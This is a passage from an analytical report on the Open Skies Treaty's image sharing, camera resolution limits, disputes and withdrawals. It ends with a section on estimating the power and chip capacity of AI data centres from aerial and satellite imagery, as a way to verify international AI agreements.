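From the start of the talks, the Soviet Union insisted on "equality in acquiring and in access to information". According to Dunay and colleagues, not every delegation welcomed the proposal, and the parties accepted it only after considerable manoeuvring. NATO at first resisted sharing raw data. It changed its position around the time of the 1990 attempt to add aerial inspections to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, when it was also softening its demands on sensors and aircraft. The delegations had still not settled the question by Christmas 1991.

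The demand made sense for a country that expected to have the weaker equipment. The resolution limits stopped the United States from taking sharper pictures than anyone else, but American aircraft could still have flown more efficiently and collected more images. That advantage was worth much less if every party could obtain those images. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because its satellites already took better images that it did not have to share.

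Even with equal access to the images, some states can learn more from them than others. Any government with trained analysts can read a photographic negative, but Dunay and colleagues point out that digital and radar data require more technology and a good understanding of the sensor. A state with satellites can also compare the shared images with its own secret ones.

### What sharing gave the parties

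Western states made about 500 flights over Russia between 2002 and early 2021, a third of all flights under the treaty, as the retired German colonel Wolfgang Richter reports in *Open-Skies-Vertrag in Gefahr* (2021). American aircraft made more than 200 flights over Russia, while Russian aircraft made about 70 over the United States.

Small states gained most from the right to request copies of images. Portugal's quota allows it at most two flights a year, but it could request images from every flight over Russia and Belarus, which at first had to accept up to 31 flights a year.

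States without a suitable aircraft could also join a flight on another state's. According to Alexander Graef's *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (European Leadership Network, 2020), European states and Canada made 57 flights on the American OC-135B between 2002 and 2019. The United States in turn made 89 shared flights over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine on European aircraft.

With satellite intelligence, by contrast, the state that owns the satellite decides what to photograph and which allies may see the result. Those allies may receive only a selection of the images or a written summary, without the originals to compare it with. In 1978, France proposed a surveillance system for Europe that could have used either aircraft or satellites, but nobody took up the proposal. The satellite version would have required either the superpowers to give other states far more access to their images or Europe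 to put the monitoring under international control.

The main benefit for the observed party is that its own copy of the images shows exactly what the other states have. Without a copy, a government has to guess what a foreign aircraft recorded over its bases, and may assume the worst. The observed party can also look for signs that a camera exceeded the resolution limit, and can expose a forgery if another state publishes an altered picture. However, it also learns which of its forces need better camouflage, which worried NATO early in the talks.

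Shared images also give governments evidence they can cite in public without revealing a secret source. The Russian Foreign Ministry did this in May 2020, when it disputed Western claims from summer 2014 that Russian forces were massing on the Ukrainian border. It said Russia had accepted 19 observation flights in the area and that the data "convincingly proved" there had been no build-up.

That is Russia's interpretation of the images, and aerial photographs usually can't support such a strong conclusion. They show only what was under the flight route on one day, and the host knows the route about 24 hours in advance. The other parties could obtain the same images and judge for themselves, but journalists and independent researchers could not, because the images go only to state agencies.

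The ministry also complained that the sharing rule worked against Russia. NATO members have agreed not to fly over one another, so their flights produce no pictures of NATO territory that Russia could request. But when a NATO member flies over Russia, all its allies can obtain the pictures. The complaint describes the flights accurately, though the imbalance comes from how NATO members use their quotas. Russia could still photograph NATO territory itself, and about 87 per cent of Russia's flights were over Europe.

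### Limits on use

Recipients may use the images "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Those purposes range from military openness to crisis prevention, so the rule gives a defence ministry considerable freedom. It would be much harder to justify giving the images to a company that wanted to study a competitor's factory.

In 2002, the Open Skies Consultative Commission also required the parties, in Decision 9/02, to treat the data as "sensitive information" and protect them. According to Graef, governments do not pass the images even to NATO or the OSCE as organisations. Richter describes one possible exception, for special flights that an international organisation requests to deal with a crisis or protect the environment. The commission must discuss such an exception, and the states concerned must expressly agree to it.

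In 2004, Dunay and colleagues already thought the restriction to state agencies looked somewhat outdated. Companies were selling black-and-white satellite images with pixels of 1 metre or even 60 centimetres to customers around the world. Open Skies images were still about twice as sharp as the best of these, but the difference was shrinking.

### Keeping copies out of other hands

The treaty had 34 parties before the United States left, and any of them could request images from any flight. The images could leak from any government that receives a copy.

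The handling rules, such as those requiring sealed film containers and laboratory observers, mainly prevent tampering and theft. Crews save digital images on removable storage, and technicians process them on computers with no network or wireless connection. Graef notes that unauthorised copies are easier to make from digital data than from film, and harder to prevent.

None of these measures can stop a government from giving its copy to an ally. Observers in the laboratory can count the copies made there, but not those a defence ministry later makes in its own offices. The resolution limit is more dependable because it protects the observed party even after a leak. An unauthorised recipient cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. A state that agreed to share measurements from its data centres would need similar protection.

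### The dispute over a former party

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and Russian officials soon asked what would happen to images of Russia. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said Moscow would need "solid guarantees" that America's allies would not pass them on. In October, he proposed that the parties exchange diplomatic notes to confirm their commitments in a legally binding form.

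In November, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, demanded that the other parties guarantee in writing that Russia could still fly over all their territory, including American bases, and that they would not give the United States data from flights over Russia. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying that the United States was pressing its allies to sign documents obliging them to hand over the data. Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation in Vienna, later claimed to have "clear evidence" of this (Reif and Bugos, *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*, 2021). The other parties rejected the allegations.

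On 11 December, Russia gave the commission a draft that would have changed Decision 9/02 to forbid any transfer of data to states outside the treaty. The other parties agreed to discuss it at the next regular meeting, on 25 January 2021. But according to Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia sent the parties a note on 22 December saying it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft in a legally binding form before 1 January.

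Sixteen European foreign ministers, including those of Germany and France, replied jointly on 30 December. They rejected the ultimatum but promised to carry out the treaty in full and offered to meet earlier in January. Some other parties sent similar replies, and some did not answer, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021). On 15 January, Russia declared the replies insufficient and announced it would start the procedure for leaving the treaty.

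The governments that refused argued that Russia already had what it was asking for, because the treaty restricted the use of the data and Decision 9/02 required the parties to protect it. Richter adds that no government could have given legally binding guarantees within days, because they would have needed lengthy ratification. Many officials also doubted that Russia was worried about the images, since American satellites could already take better ones. They suspected that Moscow wanted to embarrass Washington and divide it from its allies.

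Russia had a better legal case than these replies suggest. Graef points out in *The Skies are Closing In* that the treaty does not expressly forbid passing data to non-members. A NATO government could have argued that showing the pictures to an ally helped prevent a crisis, one of the treaty's purposes. Richter, who thought the guarantees unnecessary, concedes that the Russian suspicion was hard to dismiss because NATO members routinely exchange confidential data. Poland had also given Russia some reason to doubt its access to American bases. In spring 2020, Poland refused to let a Russian flight pass over the site of a future American missile defence base at Redzikowo, though it later allowed the flight.

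The military harm from a leak would nevertheless have been small. Until November 2020, the United States had the right to request all of these images, and Russia had accepted that for nearly nineteen years. The images were no more revealing after the American withdrawal, but Russia could no longer fly over the United States in return. It might have had to accept up to 42 flights a year whose images could reach Washington, while receiving none of American territory. This supports the view of Graef and the Carnegie Endowment that Moscow cared more about equal status with the United States than about military secrets.

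In theory, the parties could have compromised by adding an explicit ban to Decision 9/02 through the commission, without involving national parliaments. In February 2021, Richter still thought a joint decision could make clear that no exception was possible without Russia's consent. The Carnegie Endowment criticises the European governments for waiting, perhaps in the hope that the new American president would rejoin the treaty or that Russia would back down. Russia gave up on the commission eleven days after submitting its draft.

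Even an explicit ban would have been impossible to verify. Graef suggested in September 2020 that the European parties and Canada publicly promise not to share the data, because such a promise would still carry political weight. Russian officials said they had ideas for technical safeguards but did not disclose them. After the withdrawal, the Russian Foreign Ministry called data transfer one of two fundamental problems that the other parties had refused to solve.

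Richter also foresaw the opposite problem, that Belarus could stay in the treaty after Russia left and informally give Moscow images of European NATO states, which could no longer fly over Russia themselves. Belarus did stay, and although Graef reports that it planned neither to conduct nor to receive flights in 2022, the sharing rule lets a party request copies of other states' images without flying.

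## What happened to the limits when technology and relations changed?

The parties to the Open Skies Treaty never changed its resolution limits. They kept the 30-centimetre figure when they replaced film with digital cameras, even as companies began to sell satellite images that were about as sharp. The disputes that weakened the treaty were mostly about where and how far aircraft could fly, and neither the United States nor Russia left because a camera had exceeded the limit.

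### Rewriting the rules for pixels

The parties needed digital cameras partly because Kodak and other manufacturers were cutting or ending production of film and the chemicals for developing it. In 2006 the commission's working group on sensors began to adapt the rules. *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* (Orych, 2015) describes the more than seven years of experiments that followed. The commission admitted digital cameras under the treaty's existing category of video cameras.

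The experts worried that software could sharpen digital images past the limit. A government can also scan a film negative and sharpen the scan, so Orych overstates the difference when she says nobody can improve film's resolution after development. Some digital cameras also produce finer detail than their pixel size suggests. A line scanner records the ground one row of pixels at a time as the aircraft moves forward. Some models have two rows of detectors, offset by half a pixel, and combining the two nearly doubles the resolution. The experts found no way to physically disable this feature and let inspectors check that it was off, so they excluded these models. They later excluded all optical line scanners, because these need heavy processing that is hard to control.

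Colour cameras needed their own tests. Some photograph the ground through several lenses, and software joins the pictures where they overlap. If the overlap were sharper than the rest, a calibration target elsewhere in the picture would not reveal it. Polish experts had nearly 110 people read target images from several cameras and found no difference between the overlap and the rest in more than 2,000 results. Other cameras have a tiny red, green or blue filter over each pixel, and software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. American experts found that the choice of estimation method hardly affects resolution.

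The parties also agreed on how to handle the data after a flight. According to Spitzer, both sides watch while technicians convert the raw data into images in a common format, copy the images and erase the raw data. They then check that the copying and erasure worked. Only the files in the common format may be kept.

Russia presented the first digital camera for certification in September 2013, and 58 experts from 22 states attended. A small Moscow company had assembled the camera, the OSDCAM 4060, from chips and lenses sold for consumer cameras. Its 40 lenses work in groups. Three groups resolve 30 centimetres from altitudes of about 1,100, 3,400 and 6,600 metres respectively, and a fourth records near-infrared light. A crew can therefore descend below low cloud and switch to another group instead of fitting a degradation filter.

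The United States withheld its signature for eight months because some of its agencies suspected that Russia's digital camera could gather too much information. Spitzer reports that the officials who won the argument considered 30-centimetre resolution from a digital camera equivalent to the same resolution from film. TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reports that in June 2014 the United States became the last party to accept the camera. Its first observation flight took place over Poland that July.

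### Russia's request of 2016

The 2014 approval covered the Antonov An-30, whose range was too short for Russia's usual flights over the United States. On 22 February 2016, Russia submitted technical data for a digital camera on the longer-range Tupolev Tu-154. The submission began a review of at least 120 days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016). Russia already used the camera on flights over Europe, but would now use it to photograph American bases.

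Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the amount of data and the ways of processing it would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on bases, ports and critical infrastructure. He said he would "love to deny" Russia the flights. Deputy defence secretary Robert Work thought the Russians were going beyond the treaty's original intent.

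Admiral Cecil Haney, head of the command responsible for American nuclear forces, was less consistent. In a letter quoted in *Russia wants to fly over US with advanced digital camera* (Associated Press), he called the treaty a critical part of Russia's intelligence collection against the United States. But *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) quotes him as saying that the flights affected his command no more than they had since 2002. Inside Defense, a trade publication, described him as "unflappable" when members of Congress asked about the Russian request.

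The State Department defended the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, its under secretary for arms control, had told Congress in December 2015 that the flights added only incrementally to what Russia learned by other means. She said that because Russia had to share its images, the United States knew exactly what Russia was photographing.

Experts from 22 parties accepted the camera in June 2016 for use on the Tu-154 and the An-30. Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights* quotes the head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as saying that the camera had been through about 300 flight and ground tests in three years.

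### Does a digital camera reveal more?

Two senior American officers gave conflicting answers when a member of Congress asked whether Russia's digital sensors were a significant concern for US nuclear forces (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, was worried about the new system. He wrote that it had a greater range and could collect many more images, and that Russia might secretly keep the raw data and later process it into images sharper than the treaty allowed. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who directed the Navy's programme for submarine-launched missiles, saw no significant concern. He wrote that the images were about as sharp as those from commercial satellites and that any party to the treaty could certify its own digital sensors.

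Benedict had the better case on sharpness. A digital camera must pass the same kind of test as a film camera, with bars of the same width, so it should not show a tank in finer detail. Rand's scenario would require Russia to cheat while the other side's inspectors watched the erasure. The raw data might also be worth less than Rand feared, since the American experts had found that different ways of processing colour barely changed the resolution. But those tests did not cover every method of sharpening, and they predate the neural networks now used for it.

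Rand and Stewart were right that one flight could gather more information. The vertical film cameras that Russia certified in 2002 covered a strip at most 5.5 kilometres wide, while the digital camera covers up to 12.4, so it can photograph more than twice the area from directly above on a straight leg of the same length, with no change in resolution. Russia was partly catching up, because the American panoramic film camera already covered a strip up to about 23 kilometres wide, though not all of it at full resolution.

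The digital images are also in colour, and a computer can search them without anyone scanning film first. Spitzer accepts that 30 centimetres means the same in both technologies, but considers these real gains. All the parties could benefit from them by requesting copies. The treaty's limit on resolution never capped the total information a flight could collect, though this was easier to overlook with film.

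The United States was complaining partly about the state of its own equipment. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, asked why the Pentagon had not simply fitted similar cameras to its own aircraft. A 2012 presidential directive had required the Pentagon to plan for them, but it did not invite bids until 2015, and the $37 million contract followed in February 2016. Engineers expected to certify the system in late 2020 or early 2021, when the United States had left the treaty or was about to leave.

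### The Tu-214ON

In September 2018, Russia presented the same digital camera on a newer aircraft, the Tu-214ON, which needed its own certification. On 11 September, the United States alone among the 23 participating states refused to sign, which blocked the certification. Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, reports that the United States gave no explanation at the time. An American official later told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts.

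The refusal lasted less than two weeks. The United States told the other parties on 19 September that it would accept the aircraft, and it signed on 24 September. A State Department official said the review had verified that the aircraft and its sensor met all the treaty's requirements.

A permanent refusal seems unlikely to have achieved much. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* pointed out that the United States had already accepted the camera on the Tu-154 and that neither aircraft carried a radar. No observation flights were taking place in 2018 anyway, because of a separate dispute between Russia and Georgia. The episode shows that a government can use certification to delay an aircraft for reasons unrelated to any measured breach of the resolution limit.

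### What satellites now sell

In 2004, the best commercial satellite images were about half as sharp as Open Skies photographs. By 2026, they were almost as sharp. Vantor, an American company formerly called Maxar, sells images at 30 centimetres from a fleet of ten satellites. According to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, Vantor's newest satellites, the WorldView Legion series, record pixels of 34 centimetres directly below them. The pixels are larger when the satellites look to the side.

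Some accounts say that satellites surpassed the treaty's resolution limit much earlier. Krepon (2016) and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, both give 25 centimetres as the resolution of commercial images. This was probably the sharpest resolution that the US government allowed companies to sell, not one that their satellites had reached. Vantor (2026) has announced 20-centimetre-class satellites for 2029, which would clearly surpass the treaty's limit.

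Albedo, another American company, launched a satellite in March 2025 that was meant to fly at about half the usual altitude and deliver photographs at 10-centimetre resolution and heat images at 2-metre resolution. By October the company had dropped its commercial imagery business, according to a headline on its website.

| Type of image | Treaty limit | Sharpest commercial satellite images in 2026 | Has the limit been overtaken? |
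|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 30 cm | About 30 cm | Matched, not yet passed |
| Radar | 3 m | About 25 cm or finer | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Heat | 50 cm | Metres | No |

Customers could buy satellite radar images sharper than the treaty allowed before any party had certified a radar for its treaty flights. Germany's TerraSAR-X, launched in 2007, provided commercial images with a resolution of about 1 metre, and in 2023 the American company Umbra published one at 16 centimetres. Orych reported in 2015 that no party had certified a radar or an infrared scanner since the treaty entered into force.

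Aircraft still take better heat images than satellites, because heat radiation has a much longer wavelength than visible light and needs a larger mirror for the same sharpness. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres and a height of 500 kilometres, a satellite would in theory need a mirror at least about 5 metres wide to separate warm and cold bars 50 centimetres across, roughly twice the width of the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4-metre mirror. A smaller mirror would be enough in a lower orbit or at a shorter wavelength. The heat camera on Germany's new Open Skies aircraft resolves 90 to 130 centimetres from 1,550 metres, which is coarser than the treaty's limit but finer than Albedo's target.

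Satellites have also bypassed the treaty's other protections. A host had at least 72 hours' notice of an observation team's arrival, and nobody could transmit images during the flight. Vantor's satellites can pass over the same place up to 15 times a day and send down images as little as 15 minutes after taking them. In clear weather, the 30-centimetre limit therefore no longer hides much from a government that can afford satellite images.

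Aircraft still have some advantages over satellites. They can fly below cloud, and both sides witness how the images are made, whereas a satellite company processes its data alone. Flights can also cost less per site. In 2019 Germany paid about 50,000 euros to rent a Swedish aircraft for one flight, which could photograph 30 to 50 military sites, at roughly 1,000 to 1,700 euros each. A sharp satellite image at short notice could cost several thousand dollars.

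A buyer of satellite images also depends on the government that licenses the satellite. Albedo's American licence required advance approval for images of sensitive government sites, according to the space news outlet Payload. The Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could ask for temporary limits on sales. An Open Skies party needs no such permission to obtain a copy of another party's images.

### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

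The cameras passed their tests, but two disputes over access went unresolved. One concerned Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania with a naval port, early warning radars and nuclear-capable missiles. In June 2014, Russia limited observation flights over the region to 500 kilometres each.

Russia said it was responding to a Polish flight that April, which had disrupted the region's airport by flying a long zigzag route. It argued that 500 kilometres was enough to photograph up to 98 per cent of the region in a single flight. The other parties replied that the treaty sets a maximum distance for flights from each airfield and does not let a host set a lower limit for part of its territory. They also objected to reduced coverage of such a heavily armed area.

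Russia's figure of 98 per cent is possible only in unusually good conditions. The region covers about 15,000 square kilometres, so a 500-kilometre flight would have to photograph a strip about 30 kilometres wide to cover nearly all of it. A crew could do this with a panoramic camera from high altitude under a nearly cloudless sky. If cloud forced the aircraft to fly so low that its camera covered a strip only 3 kilometres wide, the crew would photograph at most 10 per cent of the region. Spitzer nevertheless thinks one flight in favourable weather could cover most military sites whose locations were already known.

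In 2017 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty and limited Russian flights over Hawaii in response. It also closed some airfields to Russian overnight stops, and Russia then closed three airfields to American flights. In February 2020, Russia let American, Lithuanian and Estonian observers fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, slightly more than the limit Russia had set. Graef could not tell whether this was goodwill or an attempt to look reasonable before an American withdrawal.

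The dispute over Georgia was about a rule that aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From May 2010 it refused flights within 10 kilometres of their borders, arguing that neither was a party to the treaty. All the other parties regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which is a party, so they held that the rule did not apply.

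The refusal hid little, because a panoramic camera can photograph ground well over 10 kilometres away from outside the border strip. But accepting the refusal would have implied that the two regions were states. In April 2012, Georgia stopped admitting Russian observers. Flight quotas require consensus, so the dispute prevented agreement on those for 2018, and no party made a quota flight that year. In March 2018, Russia offered to reopen the strip if Georgia accepted its flights again, but the two countries never settled the dispute.

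Russia also had complaints. It said Britain and France denied access to overseas territories, and until 2016 the United States had not completed arrangements for flights over some of its islands, including Guam, which has a major military base. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia invited the other parties to fly over it. They declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian, so the naval base at Sevastopol went unobserved.

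One group of complaints concerned altitude requirements that affected image quality, but none involved a camera that was too sharp. Russia accused Britain, Norway and Canada of requiring altitudes at which it could not use its minimum set of sensors, while other parties objected to high minimum altitudes over Moscow and Chechnya. Spitzer attributes some of these cases to differences in national air traffic rules.

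### Two withdrawals

On 21 May 2020, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the treaty, giving Russian non-compliance as the main reason. Most other parties shared the concerns about Kaliningrad and the Georgian border but wanted to resolve them through diplomacy. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

Joe Biden had criticised the decision to withdraw as a candidate, and after he took office Russia said it might reconsider its own plans if the United States returned. But rejoining would probably have required a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that returning to a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". The Air Force put its two Open Skies aircraft in storage, and on 27 May the administration told Russia it would not rejoin.

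Russia was already preparing to leave after failing to get the guarantees it wanted on sharing images with Washington. Its lower house of parliament approved withdrawal unanimously on 19 May 2021. Russia gave formal notice on 18 June and ceased to be a party on 18 December. Not long before, Russia and the United States had both planned to keep flying. Russia had spent years modernising its aircraft and cameras, and the US Congress had approved money for two new aircraft in 2018.

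### The treaty with 32 parties

The treaty remains in force for 32 parties, with the same resolution limits, but few of them have reason to fly over one another. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO since the United States and Russia withdrew from the treaty, so 28 of the parties are now NATO members, which do not conduct observation flights over one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion closed Ukraine's airspace to civil aircraft in February 2022.

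The parties were already struggling before the invasion. At their quota conference in October 2021, some still applied to fly over Russia in 2022. Russia refused, and at the end of the year the parties had not agreed on how to distribute the flight quotas. Graef counted eight states with certified aircraft. Bulgaria had stopped flying, Canada and France shared a single set of sensors, and Sweden had decided to stop renting out its aircraft. Germany had spent around 120 million euros on an aircraft that was still awaiting certification. In July 2021 it used the aircraft outside the treaty, to photograph flood damage in western Germany.

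In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that European officials were willing to discuss reviving agreements for preventing conflict with Russia. The Open Skies Treaty was one example, according to summaries of the report by Meduza and RIA Novosti (*СМИ*, 2026, in Russian). The officials also wanted Europe included in the Abu Dhabi talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States, though they expected no breakthrough there. Neither summary mentions a proposal on sensors or resolution.

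In 2020 Graef wrote that, to rejoin the treaty, the United States would have to apply like any new member, accept all the commission's past decisions, and renegotiate its quota, its airfields and the length of flights from them. Russia had ruled out a simplified procedure for the United States, and would presumably face the same requirements if it sought to return. The parties would then have to decide by consensus how many flights each could make over Russia.

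## What can be seen of an AI data centre from above?

States that agreed to limit or monitor large AI projects would want to know where the biggest data centres are, how much computing each could do and whether it is running. Much of this is visible from above. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs bulky outdoor equipment to bring in power and remove the heat.

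### Signs outside the building

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes size estimates for AI data centres around the world. According to its *Methodology*, a site with cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation is probably a data centre rather than a warehouse or factory.

The data hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look similar, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges. Substations in the United States are typically open grey yards with transformers and steel frames, while those in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside buildings. Backup generators look like rows of shipping containers.

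The cooling equipment is the best visible indicator of a site's power. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, have a few fans, each several metres across. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, have many small fans arranged in a grid.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that analysts can identify most of these features in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but that chiller fans are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres. The table applies the three Open Skies limits to ordinary photographs. The generator and chiller fan sizes are typical values.

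| Sign | Typical size | 3 m pixels | 50 cm pixels | 30 cm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Hundreds of metres long | Outline visible | Roof equipment visible | Same, but sharper |
| Construction | Whole site | Cleared land and new roofs visible | Foundations and steel frame visible | Same, but sharper |
| Substation | Tens of metres or more | Yard visible | Transformers visible | Same, but sharper |
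| Backup generators | 3 by 12 m | Row visible at best | Countable | Countable |
| Cooling tower fans | Up to 5.5 m | Not countable | Countable | Measurable |
| Chiller fans | 90 cm | Invisible | Blurred together | Barely countable |

Open Skies radar, which is limited to 3-metre resolution, would show less than the 3-metre column suggests, because radar images are harder to read than photographs.

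Construction is visible in even coarser images. On 14 October 2024, a free satellite image with 10-metre pixels showed the outline of a new data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced the project the next day. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but images from May and June show concrete slabs still being laid on the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

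Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so other states would usually have many months' warning. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install. A state that later wanted to keep this secret could not remove the images from commercial archives.

Images can also show whether an owner is keeping to a limit. In April 2025, photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Federation, the company had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

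### Estimating power from fans

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units. They estimate how much heat each one can remove from features such as the number and width of its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment:

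IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The analysts usually calculate the whole site's peak power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

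Few estimates are likely to be this close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. When Epoch AI compared the model with other estimates of the same sites, its results were between 77 and 118 per cent of those estimates. However, the analysts had adjusted the model using the same data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would work on a new site. Epoch AI also estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. A site estimated at 200 MW would therefore have a one in five chance of falling outside the range of about 140 to 280 MW.

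The largest known error occurred at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of this kind could go unnoticed.

The model does not work for Amazon's standard data halls, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. For xAI's Colossus, which has both cooling towers and chillers, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

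Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of the site's power, which a secretive state might not publish.

Floor area is another guide to a data centre's power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses it to help estimate missing power figures, because floor area and power are highly correlated at American sites. The same method could badly mislead an analyst studying Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The buildings in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, so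 they probably do not contain powerful AI chips.

### From megawatts to chips

Suppose an analyst has only an image of the Omaha building and does not know its owner. The cooling overhead of an efficient site should be between 1 and 1.2, and a value of 1.1 gives an IT power of about 191 MW.

To estimate the number of chips, the analyst divides this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by other equipment. Nvidia's B200 chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts in a large server, and Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 for the other equipment brings the total to about 2.1 kilowatts. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kilowatts.

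Because the chips also differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and a 910C as about 0.76.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 137 MW | 191 MW | 268 MW |
| Number of chips, if all are B200s | 65,000 | 92,000 | 128,000 |
| Computing in H100-equivalents, if all are B200s | 164,000 | 229,000 | 321,000 |
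| Number of chips, if all are 910Cs | 91,000 | 127,000 | 178,000 |
| Computing in H100-equivalents, if all are 910Cs | 69,000 | 97,000 | 135,000 |

The highest power figure is about twice the lowest. If the analyst does not know the chip type, the estimate of computing capacity ranges from 69,000 to 321,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost five. Empty racks could widen the range to a factor of six, because the low figure would fall to about 53,000 if only 76 per cent of the racks were in use.

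The real building holds neither type of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, from four types of Google's own chips.

Knowing who owns a data centre makes the estimate of its power much better, as at Horinger. Cottier and Bye estimated that the four buildings there with dense cooling could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 per cent, a figure that no satellite image could have provided. It is the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. This leaves about 216 MW for the four buildings, including 170 MW for the three already running.

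Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings contained, assuming that each chip went into use four months after its sale. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90 per cent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

This is precise enough to distinguish Horinger from much larger sites. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity by the central estimate, and eight times by the highest. But if an agreement limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors could not tell from the images whether Horinger complied.

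### Signs that a site is running

Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. Epoch AI's analysts saw these ghosts at Horinger's first building in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third that August. In March 2026, they also saw what appeared to be water vapour above the first building's cooling towers. At another site, described in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, they relied on fan movement and cars parked at the entrances.

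A moving fan shows that a cooling unit was on at that moment, but not how many chips were working. Parked cars are weaker evidence that a data centre is operating, because construction workers and maintenance staff also drive to work. A cooling tower may be running even when no vapour is visible, since vapour is hard to see in warm, dry air.

Thermal images could show more, because the heat a site gives off depends on how much electricity it uses. Friedland (2025) used free images from the American satellite Landsat 8, which records heat in pixels about 100 metres wide, to show that a data centre in Atlanta was warmer than its surroundings. This example covers only one site, and sunlight can also make a large roof warmer than the ground nearby.

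Commercial thermal images are much sharper. The British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu said the image clearly showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The mine uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Payload reports that the satellite HotSat-1 took the image before the satellite's camera failed, so the image was not new when SatVu released it.

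SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) goes further and states that a site's heat changes with its workload and often reveals the start of operations days or weeks before any announcement. The article gives no measurements to support this, and SatVu sells the images. The article also promises monitoring in any weather, but cloud blocks the heat radiation the camera records.

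The physics supports a weaker version of SatVu's claim. A thermal camera measures how warm a surface is, not how much heat is flowing from it, and sun and wind change the temperature. A cooling tower releases most of its heat in water vapour, so its surface can stay fairly cool even under heavy load. To convert temperatures into megawatts, an analyst would need some images taken when the site's power use was known.

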